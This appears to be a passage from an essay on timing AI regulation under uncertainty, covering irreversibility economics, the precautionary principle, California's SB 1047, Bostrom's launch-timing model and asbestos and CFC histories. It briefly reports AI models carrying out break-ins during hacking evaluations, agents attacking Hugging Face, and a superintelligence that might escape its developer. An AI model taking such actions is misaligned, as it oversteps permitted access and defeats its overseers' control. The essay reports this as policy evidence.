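Arrow, Fisher and Henry studied fairly simple choices. In *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, Epstein (1980) asked whether people who expect better information should always keep more options open. Epstein counts one source of information as better than another if everyone who might use them would do at least as well with the first.

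When a choice is all-or-nothing, the prospect of better information is never a reason to commit now. If a decision fixes everything that follows, later information cannot change its value, but it can raise the value of waiting. The same holds in Epstein's example of a planner who can turn farmland into highways but not the reverse. The more the planner expects to learn about the future value of farms and roads, the less land they should pave now.

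For saving, however, Epstein found that people who expect to learn more before their next decision should sometimes spend more today, even though spending leaves them fewer options later. Better information lets them use their savings more effectively, which is a reason to save more, but it also means that a smaller amount may be enough. Expecting to learn more can likewise raise or lower the amount of capital a firm should install before it knows the price of its product.

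Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found the same problem with pollution. They compared two societies that face the same risk today, only one of which expects scientists to learn more before the next decision, and asked which should cut back more now. In their model, people consume *c*₁ of a possibly toxic product in the first period and *c*₂ in the second. The damage is *x*(*dc*₁ + *c*₂), where *x* is the unknown toxicity and *d* is the share of early consumption that is still harmful later.

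The prospect of better information has two opposite effects on how much a society consumes now. The society will be able to adjust its later consumption to the true danger, so it expects to be better off and can consume more now. But it will also respond more strongly to what it learns, for example by consuming heavily after good news, which makes its future more variable. A prudent society prepares for this by consuming less now.

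Which effect is larger depends on how welfare *v* changes with resources. Risk aversion is *A* = −*v*″/*v*′, and prudence, which measures how strongly people save against uncertainty, is *P* = −*v*‴/*v*″. For the common types of welfare function that Gollier and colleagues examine, the prospect of better information is a reason to hold back only if *P* is greater than 2*A*. If relative risk aversion is a constant γ and people have resources *w*, then *A* = γ/*w* and *P* = (γ + 1)/*w*, so the condition is that γ is less than 1. At γ = 1, welfare is the logarithm of resources, as in the earlier gamble with society's 100 units, and the prospect of learning makes no difference. Estimates of γ range from 0.1 to 100, so the theory gives no general answer.

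Irreversibility is another reason for caution. Gollier and colleagues represent it by assuming that nobody can remove the toxic stock faster than it decays. In a simulation with γ = 0.5, good information cut the best level of early consumption from 10 to 4, and the irreversibility constraint cut it further, to less than 2. With γ = 2, the two effects worked against each other, so early consumption could rise or fall. Precautions can be irreversible too. A government that pays for pollution controls and then learns that the damage is small cannot get its money back, which is a reason to wait before regulating.

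Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) defended the original result in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*. They argued that the published conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so caution may still be right where those conditions fail, and that true exceptions are unusual.

This dispute matters more for the wider use of AI than for the decision to build the first superintelligence. If one system could cause an irreversible catastrophe, that decision is close to all-or-nothing, and Epstein's simple argument applies. But people adopt AI gradually, and its effects accumulate as pollution does, so the mere prospect of learning more is a weaker reason to go slowly.

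### The case for slow adoption

Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) studies how fast an economy should adopt a technology like AI. In its model, each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may eventually cause a disaster, after which some sectors will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster is evidence that one is less likely, so society should adopt the technology first in the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage, then expand to others as it becomes more confident.

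In their numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes an average of 20 years to arrive. Half the sectors using AI would then be unable to stop using it. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability that one is still coming falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and AI by 2.6%, full adoption should take about 40 years, rising to almost 60 if AI improves by 3.8%.

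In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a technology that improves faster should spread more slowly. They assume that a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, so faster improvement makes the potential damage grow faster. Faster improvement also makes the distant future more important relative to the present, so the benefits lost to a short delay matter less by comparison.

These results, however, are very sensitive to the gap between the discount rate and the rate of improvement. The example discounts future gains and losses by 4% a year, and at the faster rate of improvement, damages grow by 3.8% a year, which almost cancels the discount. For the most dangerous sector, the loss from being stuck with a harmful technology from the start is about 336 times its initial yearly output at the slower rate and 2,050 times at the faster rate. Much of the extra caution therefore comes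 from how close 3.8 is to 4. If AI improved faster than 4% a year, the sums would become infinite and the model would not work, yet many people expect superintelligence to bring much faster growth. The paradox also depends on large damages. If the damage is smaller than what the technology produces, faster improvement is a reason to adopt it sooner.

The argument about companies is stronger because it holds whatever the right speed of adoption is. A firm that bears only part of the damage will adopt AI too early. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for the platforms. A single tax on AI would slow adoption in every sector but could not stop such firms from adopting first. Governments could prevent this by banning AI in the most dangerous sectors until the risk had fallen far enough.

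In the model, AI causes damage in the sectors that adopt it. But a superintelligence that escaped from its developer could do harm before any other company had adopted it, and slow adoption would not prevent that.

### Harms that appear only in use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, society learns about the danger simply because time passes. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and argues that it will not reveal some harms. A new social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but change how people behave once millions use it. If people can discover a harm only by using AI, they will not learn about it by delaying adoption.

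The first worked example shows how much this matters. Suppose that *p* is still 10%, but a harmful system causes a loss of 100 in each period it runs, and society can switch it off. If only use can reveal the harm, using the system everywhere has an expected value of −1 in the first period. Society then keeps a safe system and switches off a harmful one, so the second period is worth 9 and the total is 8. Waiting would gain nothing, because society would know no more a period later. If a laboratory could reveal the harm for free, waiting would be worth 9, slightly more than the 8 from using the system at once.

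Suppose that nobody can switch the system off, though society can still decide not to expand its use. At a 10% risk of harm, using it everywhere at once is worth −2, as before. In Gans's model, the chance of noticing a harm equals the share of the economy that uses the system. Society then does best to start with 45% of the economy and expand to all of it if no harm appears, which is worth about 1. At a risk of 8%, the best starting share is 57.5%. If society could not learn from use, it should use the system everywhere at 8% and nowhere at 10%, so the chance to learn should lead an optimist to start smaller and a mild pessimist to try the system.

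Fisher and Hanemann drew the same distinction in 1985, in discussing when to develop natural resources. Nobody can be sure that there is enough oil under the sea off California without drilling. But biologists can find out whether a wild plant has medical uses without anyone clearing the land where it grows. They thought the second situation was often more relevant, since research can usually reveal environmental losses.

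Both situations are likely to arise with a superintelligence. Experiments on weaker models may reveal something about how training shapes a system's goals, but they can hardly show what will happen when a thousand firms use an obedient system to cut costs. Gans focuses mainly on harms of this second type, such as job losses and misinformation, and notes that most fears of catastrophe are about artificial general intelligence, not today's systems.

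Gans's case for early use also assumes that small-scale use does only small-scale harm. Tewari (2026), in *Pilot Early, Commit Late*, makes a similar assumption about companies that try out AI before adopting it fully. A company can abandon a pilot, so it can lose no more than the cost of the pilot. A superintelligence, however, might be able to cause the full loss of 200 from a single data centre. At a risk of 10%, no amount of use would be worthwhile, because even the smallest trial would carry an expected loss of 20 and society could gain at most 18. Learning through use is a good strategy for social effects that build up gradually, but only once there is strong evidence that the system will not cause a sudden catastrophe.

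### The precautionary principle

International agreements have turned some of these ideas into the precautionary principle, which has weak and strong forms. In the weak form, lack of full proof of harm is not by itself a reason to delay protective measures. The Rio Declaration of 1992 applies this to cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage to the environment, and a French law of 1995 adds that the cost must be acceptable.

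The weak form is hard to object to, but it does not decide much. Under it, lack of proof is not an excuse for doing nothing, but governments still compare costs and benefits in the usual way. In the example of waiting to regulate, a government that follows it may still wait if *r* is high enough. Treich adds that a precaution, unlike ordinary prevention of a well-understood risk, should be temporary, because people take it while their knowledge is still changing.

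Under the strong form of the precautionary principle, people who want to do something that might be dangerous must first show that it is safe. The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and environmental activists issued in 1998, put the burden of proof on those who propose an activity. The Future of Life Institute's proposed ban applies the same idea to superintelligence.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle cannot guide anyone, because precautions carry risks too. A country that rejects nuclear power may burn more coal, which also kills people. Requiring more tests of a new drug protects patients if the drug is harmful but delays their treatment if it works. If every risky action has to wait for proof of safety, precautions have to wait too. Sunstein thought the principle seemed to give clear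 advice only because people notice some risks and overlook others.

This is a convincing objection to the strong form as a universal rule, but it does not show that the risks on each side are equal. In the first worked example, delaying by one period loses at most 10, while building can lose 200. Sunstein accepted a narrower rule for catastrophes whose probability is unknown, so long as governments also consider the losses and new risks the precaution creates. For superintelligence, those include the diseases it might have cured during the delay and the chance that a less careful developer builds it instead.

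A rule that allows action without proof can also be abused. In *Precautionary principle*, Gollier and Treich warn that interest groups can exploit a lack of evidence, and that politicians can use the principle for demagogy or protectionism. For instance, an AI company could support a requirement for strict proof of safety mainly because its smaller rivals could not afford to meet it.

### Deciding without known probabilities

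The worked examples all assume a value for *p*, but experts disagree widely about it. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that governments should not restrict AI based on such estimates. The law professor Matthew Tokson replied in Lawfare that governments already act on risks they cannot measure precisely, such as pandemics and climate change. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson, 2024) recommends maximin, the rule of choosing the policy whose worst outcome is least bad.

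Maximin needs no probabilities, but it can be extremely cautious. Building the system in the first example could lead to a loss of 200, while the worst outcome of never building it is 0. Following maximin therefore means never building it, even if the risk is one in a billion and the benefits are enormous. Testing first does not help unless the test is perfect, because a harmful system might still pass. Tokson sensibly limits the rule to risks that are more than trivial, but deciding which risks are trivial requires at least a rough idea of their probability.

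Sunstein's objection also applies to maximin. If a pandemic that only a superintelligence could stop would also cause a loss of 200, then refusing to build one has a worst outcome of −200 too, and maximin no longer gives a clear reason to refuse. The result can depend on which disasters are included in the analysis, which is a problem when the dangers in question are ones nobody has foreseen.

Another rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret, meaning the gap between what a choice yields and what the best choice would have yielded. If the system is safe, never building it misses 20, and waiting for a perfect test misses 10. If it is harmful, building at once loses 200 that could have been avoided. Waiting therefore has the smallest maximum regret, at 10. With an imperfect test, waiting could also end in a regret of 200, so never building would have the smallest maximum, at 20.

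Tokson also thinks experts can estimate the risk roughly by breaking it into steps. They can use past progress to judge whether AI will surpass people, past failures to judge whether it will have the wrong goals, and the extinction of other species to judge what might happen next. They then multiply the probabilities of the steps to get an overall estimate. But small disagreements about each step multiply too, so three steps at 50% each give 12.5%, while three at 20% each give 0.8%.

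It may be more honest to give a range of probabilities than a single figure. If *p* could be anywhere from 1% to 20%, building at once is worth between 17.8 and −24, and waiting for a reliable answer is worth between 9.9 and 8. A cautious planner can compare the worst cases, −24 and 8, and wait. A less cautious planner could give some weight to each end of the range, but building at once would look better only if the bad end got less than about 20% of the weight. Many people also prefer a known risk to an unknown one, which Gollier and Treich mention as a possible further reason for precaution.

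Often people only need to know whether the risk is above or below a threshold. The median estimates of extinction risk from the 2022 forecasting tournament, 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among forecasters, do not concern any particular system, but they can stand in for *p*. If the loss is 20 times the benefit from one period, the threshold for waiting is 4.8%, and both groups should build. If the loss is 2,000 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.05%, and both should wait. Their disagreement changes the decision only when the threshold falls between their estimates. At 200 times the benefit, the threshold is 0.5%, so the experts should wait and the forecasters should build. To use this method, people need a rough idea of how much benefit they would lose by waiting one period and how large the loss from building could be.

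## What does it cost to act too early, and what to act too late?

A government may impose rules that do no good if it acts too early, and may lose its best options if it acts too late. It can rarely tell in advance which mistake it will make. California's legislature and governor disagreed about this in 2024, over a bill to regulate the most expensive AI models.

### What SB 1047 would have required

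The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to some expensive modifications of them. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The term also covered losses on that scale from a model that acted with little human supervision and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Because the definition included other grave harms of comparable severity, the bill also covered dangers that nobody had described.

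Before training such a model, a developer had to protect it from theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety plan that included tests for critical harm. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or materially enable such harm. From 2026, outside auditors would check compliance every year. Developers had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours of learning about them. If a violation did harm or threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training computation, and up to 30% for later violations.

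The legislature passed SB 1047 in late August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California must not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing, and he thought this bill lacked that basis.

### Rules for the wrong technology

Newsom objected mainly that the bill picked out models by size and cost. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and the public would then have a "false sense of security". The bill also applied regardless of whether people used a model for something risky or trivial.

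The legislators had partly anticipated this. From 2027, a state agency would update the computing threshold every year, subject to approval by a new nine-member board. But the agency could not lower the $100 million minimum, which changed only with inflation. If a model that cost $5 million to train had proved dangerous, the legislature would have needed to pass another law.

Outdated rules can stay in force for a long time. The last significant international agreement on outer space has remained almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. A law that expires unless legislators renew it avoids this problem, but it also gives opponents a regular chance to end a law that works. A bad rule can also take the place of a good one, which is a worse danger. Bostrom has warned of "safety theater", in which companies put their effort into paperwork that doesn't address the real risks.

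### Lives that faster progress might save

More people could also die if superintelligence is delayed. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) therefore compares building one to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient.

His simplest calculation assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence gave everyone the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 more years. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97%. This limit depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would cure ageing. If it added only 20 years to life expectancy, the limit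 would be about 33%.

This compares launching now with never launching, but people can also wait while researchers make the system safer. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at *p*₀ and falls at a steady rate *r*. If people launch after *t* years, their expected remaining life is

*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁,

where *m*₀ = 1/40 is the yearly death rate before a launch and *m*₁ = 1/1,400 is the rate after a successful one. The first term counts the years people live while they wait. The second is the chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, multiplied by 1,400 years.

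The best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*). If researchers remove a tenth of the remaining risk each year, that level is about 19%. Another year of work would then cut the risk by about 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about four fifths of them, or 2% of all people, would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss are about equal.

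The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* show how the best wait changes as Bostrom adds further assumptions. With the same rate of safety progress, they give these results:

| Assumptions | Risk starts at 20% | Risk starts at 50% | Risk starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only years of life count | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| The future counts for 3% less each year | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
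| In addition, life after the launch is twice as good | no wait | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| In addition, each extra year of life matters less than the one before | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

In Bostrom's model, if the risk of superintelligence killing everyone starts at 5%, launching at once is best in every row of the table. Very slow safety progress also favours launching early, because waiting then achieves little. With progress of 1% a year and no discounting, launching at once is best even at a 50% risk.

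In Bostrom's model, large eventual benefits mean that even a short delay causes a large loss, because a person who dies during the delay loses all 1,400 years. Large benefits were a poor argument against a short delay in the earlier example of waiting to build, where everyone could still enjoy them later.

The harm from waiting depends on how many people die in the meantime. The model assumes a constant death rate of 2.5% a year, which gives the right average lifespan but too many deaths in the near term, because most people alive today are young enough that their deaths are decades away. Bostrom's figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.8% of the world's population. With that death rate in the same formula, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, rather than 19%. If the risk starts at 20%, the best wait becomes roughly ten years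 instead of eight months.

Bostrom also thinks the timing of a pause matters more than its length. Once developers have a system that is ready to launch, they can study it instead of weaker models, so he expects safety to improve very quickly for a few months and fairly quickly for another year. He therefore advises moving fast until such a system exists and then pausing briefly before releasing it. This advice assumes that developers can study the system without losing control of it. Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's hacking tests are a reason to doubt that they can.

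In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom objects that Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, and mostly counts their wellbeing instead of what they want. Most people would probably find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse for a chance to live to 1,000. Haggstrom thinks nobody should build superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Some readers raised a separate concern that a bad launch could leave many people in permanent servitude, which might be worse than death.

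In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the existing-people view all things considered, but that it might be part of a more plausible view. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on distant generations. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make it better to wait longer, since people could then survive the delay.

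The lives lost to delay are a serious argument against an indefinite ban, though a much weaker one against a bill like SB 1047, which required plans and tests, not a general halt. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* warned that the bill could slow a field with great promise for medicine. But a few months of extra testing would do far less harm than the delays in Bostrom's tables, and Bostrom says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

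### Power, attention and credibility

Early rules can also put too much power in a few hands. A pause has to be enforced, and Bostrom fears that a strong system of control could push a country towards totalitarianism. If the rules exempt national security, work may move to the military, where the public sees less of it. Rules are also harder for small firms to follow, because they have fewer lawyers. Andrew Ng, the sceptic who made the Mars comparison, asked the San Francisco broadcaster KQED whether startups should be hiring lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks".

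Few startups train models that cost $100 million, so SB 1047 would not have applied to most of them directly. Ng argued more convincingly that the threat of legal action might discourage large companies from sharing their software with small ones.

But power can also become concentrated without any rules. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse describe how a leading company could use a temporary advantage to buy up scarce resources and shape regulation in its favour. A dictator needs soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, but could do without them if AI systems did their jobs. The danger of concentrated power is therefore more a reason to limit regulators' powers and the burden on small firms than a reason to wait.

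Some critics thought California's SB 1047 would draw attention away from harms that AI was already causing. In an August 2024 letter, Representative Zoe Lofgren complained that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and job losses. Legislators do have limited time, but in the month before he vetoed SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks. Work on SB 1047 therefore did not stop the legislature from dealing with present harms.

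False alarms can damage the people who raise them. Bostrom suggests that if a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. Even an accurate warning that a danger has a 10% chance of happening will look false nine times out of ten. Someone who gives five such warnings about unrelated dangers has a 59% chance of seeing none of them come true. It is also hard to prove that a precaution was necessary if it prevented the disaster.

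People who warn of a risk can limit the damage by giving a probability and a date, and by asking first for measures that would be useful anyway. They cannot avoid it entirely, and trying to would mean giving in to the fear of looking foolish that Yudkowsky described.

### The time that precautions take

The most predictable problem with acting late is that a precaution may not be ready in time. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that new institutions and treaties can take years to negotiate, and that a superintelligence would not necessarily speed this up much. People also need time to learn. If humans still make the important decisions after superintelligence arrives, they will rely partly on what they learned beforehand.

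California shows how slowly even a willing government can act. If Newsom had signed SB 1047 in September 2024, the first audits would have been due in 2026 and the first updated thresholds in January 2027. Instead he set up a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. The next month, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of a narrower bill that later became law, proposed yearly audits starting in 2030, to allow time for enough auditors to become available. If Irving is right to expect superintelligence in two to three years, those audits would have started too late.

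A state can train auditors and set up a reporting office before it knows exactly what they will look for. This work is slow, and the usual objection to acting early, that rules written in a hurry are bad rules, doesn't apply to it. The objection is a good argument for leaving details such as thresholds until later.

### Decisions that are hard to reverse

The chance to take precautions can end suddenly. Nobody can recall a model's weights once they are published, so the shutdown requirement in California's SB 1047 covered only the copies a developer controlled. If an openly released model turns out to have a dangerous ability, it is already too late for precautions.

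Open models have also been essential to research on safety and on how models work inside, according to the R Street Institute letter, and they give more people access to advanced AI. But withholding a model is an easier mistake to correct than releasing it, because a developer can release a model later but can't take it back once it's released. This favours testing a model's new abilities before releasing it. How much the delay achieves depends on other developers. If one of them will release a similar model in six months, withholding this one gives society six months to prepare.

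Regulation also gets harder as an industry grows. MacAskill and Moorhouse think restraint is easiest to agree on while nobody knows who will win. Two rivals racing to build superintelligence might each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the resulting power and wealth to a 20% chance of all of it, so they could promise in advance to share. After the race, the winner would have no reason to make that promise. AI researchers can pressure reckless companies today by refusing to work for them, but they will lose most of that influence once AI does their jobs.

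The Nation (2024) listed OpenAI, Google and Meta among the opponents of SB 1047, and one of the bill's sponsors blamed the veto on a rich industry's power. Newsom gave other reasons, and we can't tell from the veto alone which reasons mattered. An early campaign can also strengthen the opposition. Bostrom warns that a push for a pause could make leading companies unite in defence, play down the risks and marginalise their own safety researchers.

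The gravest harm from acting late is one that nobody can undo, such as extinction or a permanent seizure of power. Bostrom would point out that ordinary deaths during a delay can't be undone either, so irreversibility alone doesn't settle when to act. But extinction, unlike a delay, would also prevent all future generations from existing.

How much weight future people deserve is a moral question, and Bostrom has worked out two very different answers. Haggstrom quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom counted future people and valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of one percentage point at 100 million lives or more. About that many people die worldwide in a year and seven months, so on that view a delay of that length would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk of extinction by only one in a hundred million. On the view in Bostrom's 2026 paper, people should sometimes launch superintelligence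 when the risk is nearly one in five. Most people's concern for the future probably lies between these views, and even a small amount of it would justify waiting much longer than Bostrom's tables suggest.

### Problems that can be left to a superintelligence

One argument for preparing very little is that the only thing to work on now is making a superintelligence trustworthy. On this view, a superintelligence with the wrong goals will take over and make other preparations useless, while people can ask a trustworthy one to solve their remaining problems.

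In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some early work has limited value, such as hiring more people to search for new drugs by hand if AI will soon be far better at it. They say the same of preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that changes what people want, because both will probably arrive late, though they would like a few people to study both.

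The argument fails when a problem arrives before the help does. AI may be able to mislead the public on a large scale before it can help govern that kind of AI. The argument also fails when the chance to solve a later problem comes early. The norms countries are setting now for autonomous weapons could affect how many armed drones they build later. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect major new agreements on the use of space by around 2027. The last one has lasted so long that the new ones may still be in force when companies can claim resources beyond Earth.

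Even a trustworthy superintelligence can help only the people who can use it and who listen to it. Civil servants in sensitive jobs in the United States and Britain cannot easily use the best publicly available AI models. Governments could change their purchasing rules and train staff now. Somebody also has to decide how an AI adviser should behave. For example, developers might tell it both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the president's orders. They would then need to decide in advance how sure it must be that an order is unconstitutional before it refuses.

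In the earlier example of a thousand firms replacing their workers, the firms would use the superintelligence as soon as it was available, and the government would soon lose its wage taxes. A superintelligence might design an excellent new tax system within hours, but legislators would still have to pass it and tax offices would have to collect the money. The government could therefore leave the details of the new system for later, but it should prepare a temporary source of revenue now.

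Nobody can sort unforeseen problems in this way, because nobody knows when they will arrive. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most new technologies in an intelligence explosion may be ones nobody has imagined yet. They propose improving how governments make decisions in general, since this would help with problems nobody has foreseen. One suggestion is to agree in advance on what counts as the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine-learning researchers.

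Leaving problems for later also requires knowing that the superintelligence is trustworthy. If tests cannot establish this, people will have to decide whether to follow its advice without knowing whether it is trying to help them. The more problems they have put off, the more they will need that advice, and the harder it will be to refuse.

### Which safety work to do first

Safety researchers face the same choice about their own time. *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (Ord, 2014) explains why some work is better done late. Someone might spend ten years making one kind of AI safer and then learn that another kind was more dangerous, or that new laws would have helped more. Ord calls this nearsightedness, because people see a danger less clearly the further away it is. He thought that research done on a specific risk in 2014 might be worth less than a tenth as much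 as the same research done later.

Other work is better done early. If a whole field is heading in the wrong direction, correcting it sooner saves more effort. A researcher who gets training early has more years to use it, and people who join a field can recruit others. Ord thought this kind of work might be worth ten times as much if people did it early. Some research also has to happen in order, so adding more people at the last minute does not help much.

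This advice suits unforeseen properties well. Money, trained people and political influence are useful against almost any danger, so they keep most of their value even when the specific danger is unknown. But when Ord wrote the essay, expert surveys suggested that most of the risk from AI was about 25 to 35 years away. If only a few years remain, his reasons for postponing direct research mostly no longer apply.

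In the more recent *Broad Timelines*, Ord says that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should plan for a wide range of dates. The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt had already given him a reason to do some direct work early. If the danger comes sooner than expected, fewer people will have worked on it, so each person's work will matter more.

Suppose a danger might arrive either in 5 years, when researchers will have done 1,000 person-years of work on it, or in 20 years, when they will have done 20,000. If the value of an extra person-year is inversely proportional to the total, it is worth 20 times as much in the first case. Now suppose that work done later is ten times as effective, because researchers know more, but is useless if the danger has already arrived. Work done now is then the better choice if the chance of the danger arriving in 5 years is above 31%.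 If an extra person-year were worth the same in both cases, that chance would have to be above 90%. These numbers are illustrative, but they show that direct work can be worth doing now even if an early arrival is less likely than not.

### The SB 1047 dispute two years later

Lofgren's main objection to SB 1047, made in a letter, was that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models leading to mass casualties or harmful weapons, and that developers did not yet have standard tests for critical harm. The Nation replied that nobody was claiming to have seen mass casualties. Most people who discuss such risks describe them as probabilities, such as a 10% chance within ten years, and a lack of past disasters does not refute such estimates.

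Senator Scott Wiener, the bill's author, answered the veto in similar terms. In his office's statement, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, he called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill had no basis in empirical evidence. He added that AI companies had made admirable promises about safety, but that nobody could enforce them.

Lofgren wanted signs that advanced models had already done serious harm. Newsom asked only for an analysis of where AI systems and their abilities were heading, and the bill's supporters thought expert opinion about the trend was already enough. A legislature that insists on evidence of mass casualties will always act too late to prevent the first ones, so Newsom's standard is more reasonable than Lofgren's. The lack of reliable tests was a better objection to the bill, because a developer cannot easily comply with a law that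 depends on measurements nobody knows how to make.

Supporters of SB 1047 would now have much more evidence to cite. In 2025 the Office of Senator Scott Wiener pointed to evidence on chemical and biological risks in the report of Newsom's own expert group. Since then, Claude Mythos Preview has shown its hacking ability, OpenAI's agents have attacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models have carried out break-ins. SB 1047 defined safety incidents to include some cases in which a model acts on its own without a user's request, so the attack and the break-ins might well have qualified.

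Opponents could answer that none of this amounted to the mass casualties the bill was meant to prevent, and that METR still considered the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models low. They could also point to gaps in the bill. Its threshold ignored the computing power that models use while they answer. Its ban on using a model that posed an unreasonable risk exempted training and reasonable evaluation, yet Anthropic's break-ins happened during evaluations. The 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents would also have been of limited use, because it ran from when a developer learned of an incident, and Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its break-ins.

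On the whole, events suggest that the legislators who wrote the bill were right about the direction of the danger, and that Newsom was right about how hard it is to write rules for it. But most of the details that now look wrong would have made the law too weak, and the legislature could have fixed them later, using what it learned from two years of safety plans and incident reports.

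## What happened with earlier technologies whose effects were unknown?

Governments have often had to choose between acting early and waiting, and for some older technologies the results are now known. The European Environment Agency, an EU body, collected many such histories in *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in two volumes in 2001 and 2013. The agency considered ignorance as well as ordinary uncertainty, and gave ozone holes and rare cancers as examples of surprises that can result from ignorance.

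### Asbestos

Mining of white asbestos began in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products from it. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, date the first warning to 1898, when Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that the dust was injuring workers' lungs. In 1899 the London doctor Montague Murray saw a 33-year-old patient who said he was the only survivor of ten people who had worked in the same room. Murray described the case to a government inquiry in 1906, but added that factories now took more care over dust, so the disease was less likely. Nobody checked the patient's story, and the inquiry did not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease.

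Insurers in the United States and Canada were refusing to cover asbestos workers by 1918. In 1930 a British government study found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of workers who had been in the industry for 20 years or more. Britain introduced the world's first asbestos dust rules the next year, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions under them before 1969. The rules also did not cover the people who installed and used asbestos products, who often breathed more dust than the people who made them.

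When Deane reported on asbestos in 1898, nobody anticipated its worst harm, which was cancer. In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll found that long-serving workers at one asbestos factory had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. In 1960 doctors in South Africa described 47 cases of mesothelioma, a very rare cancer, and found earlier exposure to asbestos in all but two. Some of the patients had only played on waste dumps as children. By 1964 most experts accepted that asbestos caused mesothelioma. In 1967 *The Lancet* still argued that it would be "ludicrous to outlaw" so valuable a material in all circumstances, because it could save more lives than it endangered. Asbestos did protect buildings from fire, but substitutes for most uses were available by the 1970s. Britain adopted a complete ban in 1998.

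Gee and Greenberg estimate that asbestos will eventually kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the European Union. According to a Dutch study they cite, banning asbestos in the Netherlands in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared about 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims and saved 41 billion of 67 billion guilders in costs.

Companies hid some of the evidence, but part of the delay arose because asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear. Doctors could only study the effects of dust levels from decades before. Factories had become less dusty in the meantime, so somebody could always argue that the current level was safe. Refuting this would take another few decades, by which time the level would have changed again. Gee and Greenberg call this the "latency lacuna". AI safety testers face the same problem on a much shorter timescale when developers replace a model before anyone has finished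 studying it.

Stricter control of asbestos dust in 1910 or 1930, as a precaution against asbestosis, would also have prevented many of the cancers that nobody yet knew asbestos caused.

### CFCs and the ozone layer

In 1974, Molina and Rowland published a theoretical prediction that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy ozone. Nobody had yet measured any loss. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, wanted to wait, and promised to stop production if credible evidence showed that CFCs were harmful. According to the chronology in the University of Leicester's *Ozone and CFC's*, the United States banned CFCs as aerosol propellants in 1978, while the European Community settled for a voluntary limit on production in 1979. Manufacturers kept using CFCs in refrigerators and foams.

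In 1985 Joe Farman and colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica each spring. The loss was much worse than anyone had predicted, because the models had left out reactions on icy cloud particles that make chlorine far more destructive. In September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first cut the main CFCs by about half, and they later tightened it to a complete phase-out.

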